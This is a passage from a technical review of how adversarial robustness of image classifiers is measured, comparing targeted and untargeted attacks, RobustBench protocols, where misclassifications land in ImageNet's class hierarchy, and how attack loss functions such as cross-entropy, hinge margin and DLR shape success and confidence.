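The untargeted accuracies from the retest are only upper bounds, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that some could be several points too high. On one architecture, an adversarially trained network had 53.96% accuracy under the untargeted attack and LLR had 52.99%. When Qin and colleagues targeted every wrong class, the accuracies fell to 48.79% and 51.13%, which put LLR ahead. They did not run this check on ImageNet.

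Gowal and colleagues ran MultiTargeted on the same plain and denoising networks at 16/255 and found them about equal. The denoising network had started with 66.8% accuracy and the plain one with 64.1%, so the denoising network lost slightly more images to the attack.

The denoising network still has the better hit rate in the 2019 retest, but only by two points, which could be chance with 1,000 images. The retest left no evidence that denoising makes a network harder to fool in general.

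### When a random target is the right test

Some attackers need a particular wrong answer. An intruder who wants a face-recognition system to open a door has to be mistaken for someone with access. For such threats, the target hit rate is the relevant measure, and untargeted accuracy makes the network look worse than it is. The plain network at 4/255 kept only 39.7% of its labels correct under untargeted attack, but attackers got the label they wanted on 0.5% of images.

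Even then, success against a random target is only a rough measure of the risk. The intruder wants a few specific labels, which may be much easier to reach than average, and can try many photographs. An evaluator concerned about a particular threat would do better to choose target classes relevant to it.

A paper that calls a network robust without naming a threat makes a broader claim. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. If any wrong label counts against the claim, the evaluator has to use an attack that accepts any wrong label. A low success rate with random targets is useful extra information, but it can't replace the untargeted result.

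Accuracy under a random-target attack, which Xie and colleagues reported, is the least useful of the three measures. It combines hits on the chosen label with all other errors, so it doesn't show how often an attacker gets that label. It also doesn't show how often an attacker can cause an error of any kind, because the attack is optimized for one specific label. It is most useful for comparison with older papers that report the same measure.

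Some evaluations run both kinds of attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) runs targeted and untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, with one random target per image for the targeted attacks. With only one target per image, running both kinds of gradient attack takes only about twice as much computation as running one.

### The RobustBench protocol

*RobustBench* made untargeted evaluation the standard for most defence papers by fixing one test. Its main ImageNet leaderboard uses an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and ranks networks by robust accuracy. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted numbers. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attack, so the website labels its CIFAR-10 leaderboard "untargeted attack".

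The *RobustBench* leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. These defences often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust, so AutoAttack could badly overestimate their robustness. ImageNet entries may take images of different sizes. An $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to each pixel whatever the image size, but a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change.

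Each RobustBench entry has two robust accuracies, one from AutoAttack and a "best known" figure that includes any stronger attack. The difference between them can decide the ranking. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training, has 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack. An attack that replaces the gradients of the modified parts with an approximation lowers this to 42.25%, which puts MeanSparse behind a network with 42.66%. That network's best known figure, from MALT, is only 0.01 points below its AutoAttack result.

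In mid-2024, MeanSparse had the best AutoAttack accuracy on the ImageNet leaderboard, at 59.64%. The previous best was 59.56%, a difference of about four images in every 5,000. MeanSparse's CIFAR-100 result fell by 2.5 points under the adapted attack, so a 0.08-point lead under AutoAttack alone is weak evidence of an improvement.

In 2019, Qin and colleagues described their 47.0% as the state of the art for this budget. They used a different attack and fewer images, so the improvement of almost 13 points is approximate. It also includes any gain in ordinary accuracy.

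## Which wrong class an untargeted attack reaches

An untargeted attack gets the same credit for any wrong label, even if it only turns one breed of sled dog into another. Kurakin and colleagues objected to this in 2016 and aimed at the least likely class instead. Later papers raise the same objection. *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021) prefers targeted attacks because an untargeted one may only turn a German shepherd into a Doberman. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) considers it unreasonable to credit an attack for turning a great white shark into a tiger shark.

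The objection hardly applies to MNIST. A handwritten 4 can look like a 9, but anyone reading a postcode needs the exact digit, and the two digits share no broader category that would make the mistake minor. If most untargeted successes on ImageNet are confusions between similar classes, a 90% success rate there is less alarming than the same rate on MNIST.

### Where transferred images land

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined the wrong labels that networks gave to adversarial images. They used PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack to alter 19,025 validation images that seven undefended networks all classified correctly, then tested the results on networks other than the one each attack had used. This produced 289,244 adversarial images that fooled another network, 173,549 of them from PGD.

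In 71.1% of cases, the new label was among the network's top five for the original image. The correct label ranked first, so the new label was one of the other four. A wrong label chosen at random would be one of those four 0.4% of the time. The paper's text gives the number of such images as 215,717, which is 75% of the total. The 71.1% in its tables would match a count of 205,717, so the text probably contains a misprint.

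Ozbulak and colleagues also grouped the classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific and supplies ImageNet's class hierarchy. The last column below gives the share of images that would stay in their group if each new label were a random wrong class. For the 130 canine classes, most of them dog breeds, that share is 129 out of 999.

| Group of the original image | Classes in group | New label in same group | Expected by chance |
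|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Clothing | 49 | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| Measuring instrument | 12 | 27.5% | 1.1% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Dogs have the highest percentage in this table partly because there are many dog classes. The percentage for cats is over 40 times what chance would give, compared with less than 7 times for dogs. Mechanisms are barely above chance, so sharing a WordNet group doesn't always make two classes easy to confuse.

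Dog-for-dog mistakes also make up only 16% of the total (45,089 of 289,244 images), which is less than the objection suggests. Dogs are still overrepresented, because the average canine photograph produced about 21 successful adversarial images, compared with 14 for other photographs.

These figures don't directly describe a white-box untargeted test, because Ozbulak and colleagues aimed each attack at a chosen wrong class and recorded the label a different network gave the resulting image. Targeted attacks rarely make another network predict the target class, so most of the labels come from attacks that missed their target. Ozbulak and colleagues wanted many images to transfer, so they used a PGD budget of 38/255, more than nine times the 4/255 that *RobustBench* uses. They also kept only images that all seven networks classified correctly, which excluded many of the harder ones.

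### White-box attacks

Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, provide the missing white-box comparison. They sorted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 11 groups, such as dogs, birds, vehicles and devices, and attacked 3,000 validation images, three from each class. The table shows their results on an undefended ResNet50. An attack succeeds if it changes the label or group that the network originally predicted. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true label is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

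| Attack | Label changed | Group changed | Top-5 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step gradient, untargeted | 100% | 40.5% | 48.2% |
| DeepFool, untargeted | 98.3% | 35.8% | 69.3% |
| SparseFool, untargeted | 99.0% | 39.0% | 89.9% |
| Multi-step gradient, least likely class | 100% | 96.9% | 1.0% |
| FilterFool, told to leave the group | 100% | 100% | 2.6% |

DeepFool repeatedly moves the image to the nearest estimated class boundary, and SparseFool changes only a few pixels. FilterFool, Shamsabadi and colleagues' own attack, imitates a photo filter and makes larger changes than the other attacks in the table.

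The untargeted gradient attack changed every label but left about 60% of the images in their original group. With random wrong labels, only about 10% would have stayed. The attack gave 336 of the 390 dog photographs (86%) the label of another breed, close to the 84.6% in the transfer study. DeepFool did the same to 352. Even without the dogs, roughly 56% of the images stayed in their group.

The untargeted gradient attack reduced the same network's top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-ranked label is correct, from 72.6% to 8.2%. Since the attack changed every prediction, the images classified correctly afterwards must all be ones the network originally got wrong. The attack accidentally corrected about 30% of the original mistakes, presumably because the true class was often the nearest alternative.

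### Why the errors fall on similar classes

Part of the explanation is in the gradient. For an untargeted attack that raises the cross-entropy loss of the true class $y$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{t\ne y}p_t\,\big(\nabla_x z_t-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

An untargeted attack moves the image towards each wrong class $t$ with a weight proportional to that class's current probability $p_t$. With logits of 5, 4 and 1, where the first class is correct, the second class has about 20 times the weight of the third. Its weight grows as the attack raises its probability. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2023) derive a similar formula for a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean images, and conclude that untargeted attacks in effect have targets. On a baseline CIFAR-10 network, 20-step PGD caused almost half of the dog images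 to be classified as cats, compared with the one in nine expected if wrong labels were random.

Similar classes are also the ones that networks confuse without any attack, so an untargeted attack pushes images over boundaries that were already unreliable. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) trained one network to sort ImageNet pictures into 10 broad classes and another to sort the same pictures into 253 narrow ones. The first was right 96.5% of the time and the second 71.2%, so most of the second network's mistakes were probably between narrow classes in the same broad class.

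Robust networks show the same pattern. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, ran an untargeted white-box attack on robust CIFAR-10 networks and found that most errors fell on a few pairs of classes. Some pairs have similar meanings, such as cat and dog or car and truck, while others, such as plane and ship or deer and frog, mainly have similar backgrounds. The errors were this concentrated even among CIFAR-10's ten classes, which Kurakin and colleagues had described as highly distinct.

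Schwinn and colleagues then added random noise to the logits during the attack, so it would try a wider range of classes, and changed the loss in other ways. The new attack succeeded more often on all 19 networks they tested. On one network it lowered accuracy by 13.8 points more than the next best loss, but on most the gain was under one point.

### Counting fewer mistakes as successes

The simplest way for evaluators to make success harder is to require the correct class to drop out of the top $k$. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) calls the corresponding property top-k prediction robustness. For DeepFool on ResNet50, the success rate falls from 98% to 35% when $k$ rises from 1 to 5. SparseFool reduces top-5 accuracy only from 90.6% to 89.9%. A top-5 rule would be far too lenient to the classifier on MNIST, where the top five contain half of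 all the classes.

Grouping the labels addresses the objection more directly. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) counts only errors that cross from one coarse class to another, using the class hierarchies of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) presents two versions of its attack. One stops when the coarse label changes, and the other stops when only the fine label changes.

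Running an ordinary untargeted attack and merging the labels afterwards isn't enough to measure how often a network's prediction can be kept in the original group under attack. On ResNet50, the prediction stays in the original group for 59.5% of images under this attack, but for only 3.1% when the attack targets the least likely class. The first figure is higher mostly because an untargeted attack can succeed without moving the prediction out of the group.

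A fair test needs a loss that rewards leaving it. If $G$ is the set of labels in the true class's group, the attack can maximise

$$\max_{t\notin G}z_t-\max_{i\in G}z_i,$$

which is positive exactly when the classifier's answer is outside the group. FilterFool uses a related loss, which pushes down every positive logit inside the group and raises the highest one outside. A PGD run with either loss takes about as much computation as an ordinary untargeted run with the same number of steps.

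Another approach is to train the network on grouped labels from the start. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) does this with Restricted ImageNet, mainly because adversarial training on the full dataset takes so much computation. Its "dog" class merges 118 ImageNet classes, so confusing two breeds doesn't count as an error. But Restricted ImageNet uses only 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all of them animals, so its results can't be treated as results for the full dataset.

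Any grouping of classes involves arbitrary choices, and a different grouping would give a different success rate. Shamsabadi and colleagues note that many of the group changes in their results are confusions between devices and containers, which may be no more serious than confusing two breeds.

### Scoring by distance or harm

A hierarchy allows finer distinctions than a single set of groups, because the evaluator can measure how far apart two classes are in the tree and treat distant mistakes as more severe. *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity* (Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez, 2021) applies this idea to attacks on iNaturalist-H, a large dataset with hierarchical labels, and designs attacks that use the hierarchy. Training with the hierarchy raised robustness by 1.85% and lowered the severity of the mistakes caused by attacks by 0.17 on average. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe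 Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes WordNet distance in its measure of how threatening a perturbation is.

Average severity can be misleading if it covers only the mistakes. Suppose one classifier makes 100 mistakes, all at a distance of 5. Another makes the same 100 mistakes and also mistakes one dog breed for another in 300 more images, each at a distance of 1. The second classifier is worse, but its average severity is 2 instead of 5. Averaging over all images, with a distance of zero for correct answers, avoids this problem. Researchers who study hierarchies usually report severity alongside accuracy, according to *Hier-COS* (2025). *Hier-COS* also criticises one of the standard hierarchy-based scores.

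Tree distance is a poor measure of harm, too. ImageNet has seven classes of fungus, including the edible hen-of-the-woods and the poisonous gyromitra. These two are close together in WordNet, but a mushroom picker who relied on the classifier could die if it labelled a gyromitra as hen-of-the-woods. Mistaking a teapot for a lampshade would be harmless, yet it counts as a worse error by tree distance.

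Weighting each mistake by its harm would solve this problem, but only when the classifier's use is known. Ozbulak and colleagues contrast mistaking one brown dog for another with misreading a road sign and causing a crash. For a self-driving car, an evaluator could assign a harm weight to each pair of true and wrong labels and look for the most harmful label the attack can reach. ImageNet is a general benchmark with no particular use, so any weights would be largely guesswork.

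### Robustness to broader mistakes

A network that resists changes from one breed to another doesn't always resist larger mistakes, as Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*. They tested versions of CLIP that earlier researchers had trained to resist attacks on ordinary ImageNet classes. These models did poorly when the attack and the test used superclasses one level up, such as "equine" for horses and zebras. Altering an image to change its predicted superclass often changed the predicted ordinary label as well.

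This result depends on CLIP classifying a picture by comparing it with a list of names. Replacing "horse" and "zebra" with "equine" changes that list, and CLIP may be less accurate with the new names. If an evaluator instead merges the outputs of an ordinary 1,000-class network, accuracy on the groups can't be lower than accuracy on the original labels, because every correct label is also in the correct group.

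Dong and colleagues trained CLIP against attacks on several levels of the hierarchy at once. With a budget of 1/255, their model had 47.8% accuracy on ImageNet under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.3% for the best earlier method. Using five hierarchies raised the accuracy to 49.1%. The gain is small, but these accuracies count ordinary labels, so it isn't just a result of more lenient scoring.

Robust networks can also confuse classes that are not similar. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. The labels came from eight very different classes, including lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' labels.

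The four networks used to create the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because the two networks used for each picture always gave different answers and exactly one of them agreed with each person. The 17 other robust networks in the study are better evidence. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. These results show that a good *RobustBench* score doesn't guarantee that a network's mistakes will seem reasonable to people. Because the pictures were generated, rather than made by slightly perturbing photographs, they aren't evidence of which labels an attack with a budget of 4/255 would produce.

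### Is a similar label still a failure?

The main reply to the objection is that a classifier has failed if a tiny change to the image alters its correct answer, whatever the new label is. The perturbation budget is supposed to be small enough that the image still shows the same thing. The *RobustBench* definition of robust accuracy follows this principle.

Ozbulak and colleagues describe many of the errors in their study as plausible misclassifications. But all seven networks had classified every one of these images correctly before it was altered, so the alteration caused the mistakes, not the difficulty of telling similar dog breeds apart. Labeling a husky as a malamute is still wrong, though the similarity between the breeds may make the mistake less harmful.

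Knowing that an untargeted attack produced a similar label also doesn't tell us much about what else an attacker could achieve. On the undefended ResNet50, the least-likely-class attack nearly always produced a label outside the group of similar classes.

This second argument is weaker for robust networks. The robust networks Qin and colleagues tested at 4/255 had only about four reachable classes per image. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), which looks for a single perturbation that works on many images, found it easier to change a prediction from one dog class to another than from perfume to padlock. If the few reachable classes are mostly similar to the true one, a robust network under attack could be much better at predicting the right group of classes than the exact class. An evaluator can check this by running an attack that must reach a class outside the group and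 reporting the result next to ordinary robust accuracy.

Some ImageNet labels are ambiguous. Shamsabadi and colleagues give "screen" and "television" as an example of labels that can be synonyms, and ImageNet also has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses". If an attack moves a picture from one of these to the other, both answers may be right. The classifier is unstable, but its users wouldn't notice a mistake. The change counts as an error only because ImageNet allows one correct label per image.

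Images with a second correct label hardly affect the results for an undefended network, because an attack can nearly always reach a label that is clearly wrong. They matter more for a robust network. If 5% of the test images had a second correct label, and that were the only other label the attack could reach on them, measured robust accuracy would be five points too low.

People can estimate the size of this error by judging whether the new label also fits the original picture in a random sample of the attack's successes. If it fits in 20 cases out of 200, about 10% of the successes are doubtful, with a margin of error of four percentage points. When an evaluator compares two robust networks on the same images, many of the doubtful cases will count against both, so the difference between their scores should be more reliable than either score alone.

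## Loss functions for a target class and the confidence they produce

The predicted label changes only when one logit overtakes another, so it provides no useful gradient. A targeted attack therefore minimizes a loss that falls smoothly as the target class gets closer to having the highest logit. The common losses differ most after the target class takes the lead, so two attacks with the same target hit rate can leave the classifier with very different confidence in that class.

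### Four losses

Let $t$ be the target class, $y$ the true class, and $\pi_1,\pi_2,\dots$ the classes in order of their logits, starting with the highest. An attack can minimise any of these:

$$\text{cross-entropy: } -\log p_t=-z_t+\log\sum_{j}e^{z_j}$$

$$\text{hinge margin: } \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i-z_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

$$\text{logit: } -z_t$$

$$\text{targeted DLR: } \frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

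Carlini and Wagner's hinge margin loss depends on the margin, the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and stops falling once the margin reaches κ. The logit loss is cross-entropy without the softmax. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) recommends it for attacks that have to work on a different model. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is the loss in AutoAttack's targeted runs, although Croce and Hein write it with the opposite sign and maximise it.

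Suppose there are four classes, with a logit of 5 for the true class, 2 for the target, and 4 and 1 for the others. The cross-entropy is 3.36, the hinge margin loss is 3, the logit loss is −2 and the targeted DLR loss is 0.86. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and affects only the logit loss, which drops to −12. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted label unchanged but changes every loss except DLR, with cross-entropy rising to 6.13 and the hinge margin loss to 6.

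The average in the targeted DLR loss's denominator prevents a zero gradient when the target has the third-highest logit on a correctly classified image. The untargeted version divides by $z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}$. If the targeted version did the same, its numerator and denominator would be equal in this case, and the loss would stay at exactly 1.

DLR's numerator compares the target only with the true class, so its value can indicate success even when a third class has the highest logit. The loss in MultiTargeted has the same problem. The hinge margin loss is better suited to measuring a target hit rate because it is negative only when the target's logit is higher than that of every other class.

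### When the cross-entropy gradient fades

Differentiating cross-entropy with respect to each logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i\quad(i\ne t).$$

The probabilities sum to one, so $1-p_t$ is the total probability of the other classes. The gradient with respect to the image is therefore

$$\nabla_x L=-\sum_{i\ne t}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_t-\nabla_x z_i\big).$$

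A gradient step raises the target's logit relative to each rival's, weighted by that rival's probability. The weights add up to $1-p_t$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability. This total is usually close to 100% at the start of a targeted attack and shrinks as the classifier becomes confident in the target. With a single rival, it is 50% when the two logits are equal, 0.25% when the target's logit is higher by 6, and 0.0045% when it is higher by 10.

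An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class, and the gradient of that loss has a total weight of $1-p_y$. If the classifier is very confident in the right answer, the gradient is almost zero at the start, before the attack has changed the prediction. In a targeted attack, the gradient fades only after the target has become the most probable class, so the fading limits confidence more than it limits the hit rate.

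A small gradient doesn't necessarily slow PGD, which under an $L_\infty$ budget uses only the sign of each entry. But in 32-bit arithmetic, $p_t$ rounds to exactly 1 when the target's logit exceeds that of a single competing class by about 17, and the computed gradient with respect to the target's logit is then zero.

Croce and Hein demonstrate the untargeted version of this failure on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy had little effect. The same attack worked far better after they divided the logits by a constant, which changes no label. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* that a network from the same source had 81.3% accuracy without an attack. Its accuracy was 79.1% under PGD with cross-entropy, which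 on its own would suggest that the network was almost immune, but 40.1% under PGD with a margin loss.

*Logit Margin Matters* tracks the logits of 50 ImageNet images during targeted attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the gap between the target logit $z_t$ and the largest non-target logits grew quickly, then levelled off at around 10. After that, all of these logits fell together. With the logit loss, whose gradient with respect to $z_t$ is always −1, the gap kept growing, although several non-target logits rose as well.

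Rescaling the logits removes this ceiling while keeping cross-entropy. If an attack divides every logit by 5 before the softmax, a lead of 50 has the same effect as a lead of 10 did before. *Logit Margin Matters* also tries dividing by the current gap between the two highest logits. The rescaled lead is then always 1 once the target is ahead, so the rescaled $p_t$ cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and at least 27% of the push remains.

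### Where the hinge margin loss stops

While the margin is below κ, the gradient of the hinge margin loss is $\nabla_x z_j-\nabla_x z_t$, where $j$ is the non-target class with the largest logit. This difference has a weight of 1 however confident the classifier is. Once the margin passes κ, the loss is constant and the gradient is zero.

With κ = 0, the loss has no gradient once the target class has the highest logit. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises the size of the change plus a constant $c$ times the loss, so at that point only the first term still has a gradient. Minimising that term moves the image back towards the original until the target's logit is about to stop being the highest. The attack therefore ends almost exactly on the decision boundary, where the target's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. The target's confidence there can't be above 50%, and it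 is lower if other classes also have high logits.

Cross-entropy, by contrast, can keep falling after the target becomes the top class. On the decision boundary, it is still at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. If a PGD run continues after its first success, the remaining steps will usually raise the target's confidence.

Both images count as hits, so this difference doesn't affect the hit rate on the model under attack. Larger margins matter mainly for transfer. Carlini and Wagner included κ so that an attacker could request them, but set it to 0 in their main experiments. With a fixed perturbation budget, an attack may give the target class the highest score without reaching the requested margin. An evaluator who sets κ to 5 should still count an image with a margin of 2 as a hit, and report separately how many images reached 5.

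### The same lead with 10 and 1,000 classes

The softmax denominator contains every class, so the confidence that goes with a given lead depends on how many classes there are. Suppose that the target leads every other class by $m$ logits and the others are all equal. Its confidence is

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-m}} .$$

A lead of 5 logits gives 94% confidence with 10 classes and 13% with 1,000. Solving for the lead gives

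$$m=\log(K-1)+\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

so 90% confidence takes a lead of 4.4 logits on MNIST and 9.1 on ImageNet. The difference is $\log(999/9)$, or 4.7 logits, at every confidence level.

In this example, counting a targeted attack as successful only at 90% confidence requires about twice the logit lead on ImageNet as on MNIST. The success rate would therefore be lower on ImageNet even if the attack moved the logits equally far on both datasets. Using the same κ for both requires the same lead, but the images that reach it can have very different confidence.

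Cross-entropy loss values also aren't comparable across the two datasets. A lead of 5 logits gives a loss of 0.06 on MNIST and 2.05 on ImageNet, while a loss of 2.05 on MNIST would mean a lead of only 0.29. For any number of classes, a loss below 0.69 means the target has more than half the probability and must be the classifier's output. A loss above $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, means the target's probability is below $1/K$, so it can't be the output. This upper limit is 2.30 for MNIST and 6.91 for ImageNet. Between the two limits, the loss alone doesn't show whether the attack succeeded.

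Cross-entropy can mislead an untargeted attack too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares two possible outputs. In one, all $K$ classes have nearly equal probability and the true class is slightly ahead. In the other, a wrong class has just over 50% and the true class just under 50%. Only the second output misclassifies the image, but the true class's cross-entropy is about $\log K$ in the first and $\log 2$ in the second. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, these losses are about 6.9 and 0.7. An attack that keeps whichever image has the higher cross-entropy would therefore discard the successful one.

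The sign of a margin has the same meaning for any number of classes. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) describes this for the untargeted margin and DLR losses, which are negative when the classifier is right and zero or positive when it is wrong. Margin sizes are harder to compare across networks, because doubling all of a network's logits doubles every margin without changing any predicted label. A margin of 5 on one network may therefore be easier to reach than a margin of 3 on another.

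### Unequal logits

Real rivals are never all equal. After an attack that targets one breed of dog, a few other breeds may be close behind while teapots and lorries are far below. The formula still works if the number of rivals is replaced by an effective number,

$$n=\sum_{i\ne t}e^{\,z_i-z_{\max}},\qquad p_t=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-m}},$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit among the rivals. The strongest rival adds 1 to $n$, a class 5 logits below it adds 0.007, and a class 10 logits below adds almost nothing. The value of $n$ is therefore between 1 and $K-1$.

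When the target leads its closest rival by 5 logits, confidence can be anywhere from 94.3% to 99.3% with MNIST's 10 classes, and from 12.9% to 99.3% with ImageNet's 1,000. Suppose the target leads 20 similar ImageNet classes by 5 logits and the remaining 979 by 15. Then $n$ is about 20 and the confidence is 88%, much closer to the MNIST range than to the 12.9% minimum for ImageNet. If the target led the 979 by only 10 logits, they would add about 6.6 to $n$, and the confidence would be 85%.

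The gap between the two datasets is therefore usually smaller than the equal-logit example suggests, but its size depends on the image, the target and the loss. For example, the logit loss can raise the logits of several competing classes along with the target's, which increases $n$. Evaluators comparing confidence across datasets should report margins too, because neither can be calculated from the other without all the logits.

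### Seven losses on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses in their $L_2$ attack on 1,000 MNIST images. Each cell below gives the mean distance for successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets. Softplus, $\log(1+e^a)$, is a smooth version of the hinge.

| Loss | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
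| Probability difference, hinge | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Probability difference, softplus | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Shortfall of $p_t$ from 50% | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Logarithm of $p_t$ | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| Logit difference, hinge | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Logit difference, softplus | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

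Among the losses that always worked, the hinge on the logit difference, which became the hinge margin loss, needed the smallest changes. Cross-entropy also always worked, but its changes were 27% larger for the easiest target and 29% larger for the hardest. The order of the losses was the same on CIFAR-10. These changes are larger than those Carlini and Wagner report for their finished attack, so their sizes are useful only for comparing the losses.

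The failures of the probability differences come from the softmax, which flattens as one class's lead grows. With two classes, the gradient of $p_y-p_t$ with respect to the logit difference $z_y-z_t$ is $2p_yp_t$, which falls from 0.5 on the decision boundary to 0.00009 when the true class leads by 10 logits. A loss that uses the logit difference directly has the same gradient at both points.

Such a large change in the gradient makes it impossible to choose a good value for $c$. If $c$ is small, the distance term outweighs the loss and the image does not move. If $c$ is large enough to move the image, the loss overwhelms the distance term once the gradient grows, and the attack moves in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. For the loss based on the shortfall from 50%, the average $c$ was about a million. With the hinge on the logit difference, the attack rarely succeeded when $c$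 was below 0.1 and always did when $c$ was above 1.

Lowering $p_y-p_t$, the true class's probability minus the target's, works less well for hard targets because it also raises the logits of other wrong classes. When the true class has nearly all the probability, the gradient pushes up the target's logit with a weight of about $2p_t$ and the logit of any other wrong class $j$ with a weight of about $p_j$. If class $j$'s logit starts 5 above the target's, it is pushed up about 74 times as strongly. The attack then tends to raise an easier wrong class, which is consistent with success falling from 80% on the easiest target to 18% on the hardest.

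Carlini and Wagner also tried three ways of keeping pixel values within the valid range. Across the three, the distance for the hardest target varied only from 5.89 to 7.50 with the hinge margin loss, but the success rate with the probability difference varied from 18% to 53%.

Their explanation for cross-entropy is less convincing. They say its gradient is also tiny near the original image, averaging $2^{-20}$, against $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial one. But the gradient of $-\log p_t$ with respect to the target's logit is $p_t-1$, which is close to −1 when the attack starts. The paper's formulas also appear to contain misprints. The cross-entropy formula has a minus sign that would make the attack lower the target's probability, and the fifth loss takes the logarithm of a negative number.

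If the fifth loss was meant to be $-\log(2p_t)$, it equals cross-entropy minus a constant and so has the same gradient. Yet the changes it produced were only 2% to 6% larger than the hinge margin loss's. The softplus of the logit difference did about as well, and with two classes it is also cross-entropy minus a constant. The experiment is good evidence against losses built on raw probabilities, but weaker evidence that cross-entropy itself needs changes more than a quarter larger.

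### Cross-entropy in targeted black-box attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues dropped the margin loss for targeted runs of Square Attack because the classes competing with the target changed. This is less of a problem for cross-entropy, which includes every class and so can reflect progress against several competing classes at once.

Suppose the target has a logit of 2 and two rivals have 5.0 and 4.9. A random change to the image lowers the first rival to 4.5 and raises the second to 5.2. The gap between the target and the highest rival grows, so an attack that uses the margin loss rejects the change. The cross-entropy falls from 3.67 to 3.63, so an attack that uses cross-entropy keeps it. ImageNet has 999 possible rivals and MNIST has nine, so on ImageNet there are many more chances for a different rival to end up with the highest logit.

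This preference for cross-entropy is compatible with Carlini and Wagner's result. Square Attack has no gradients, keeps only changes that lower the loss, and stops at the first success, so the number of queries a loss needs to reach the boundary matters. Carlini and Wagner measured how close to the original image a gradient-based attack could finish. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also uses a margin loss for untargeted black-box attacks and cross-entropy for targeted ones. Its tests include CIFAR-10, so this division isn't limited to datasets with many classes.

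In untargeted attacks, the ranking reverses. Tariolle and Yger ran Square Attack on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with both losses. It succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy. Untargeted cross-entropy only lowers the true class's probability, and the lost probability can go to any of the 999 wrong classes. Tariolle and Yger call the resulting wandering between classes "class drift".

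They confirmed this explanation by running the untargeted attack briefly, then switching to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class scored highest at that point. With cross-entropy, the success rate rose from 85.0% to 98.0%. The margin loss did not improve, since it already tracks the highest-scoring wrong class. Switching after 5 iterations worked as well as switching after 500.

Tariolle and Yger expect less drift on datasets with fewer classes, but they tested only ImageNet. Square Attack with untargeted cross-entropy succeeded on all 100 images for each of the four other standard ImageNet networks they tried, so a large number of classes isn't enough to cause failures.

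### The probability margin loss

For their million-image evaluation, Xie and colleagues designed an untargeted loss that measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits:

$$L_{pm}=\max_{i\ne y}p_i-p_y .$$

If $j$ is the leading wrong class, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L_{pm}=p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y)+p_j\,\nabla_x\log p_j .$$

The first part is an untargeted cross-entropy attack on the true class, and the second is a targeted one towards the leading wrong class. Each is weighted by its class's current probability. Without these weights, the two add up to the ordinary logit margin, because $\log p_j-\log p_y=z_j-z_y$.

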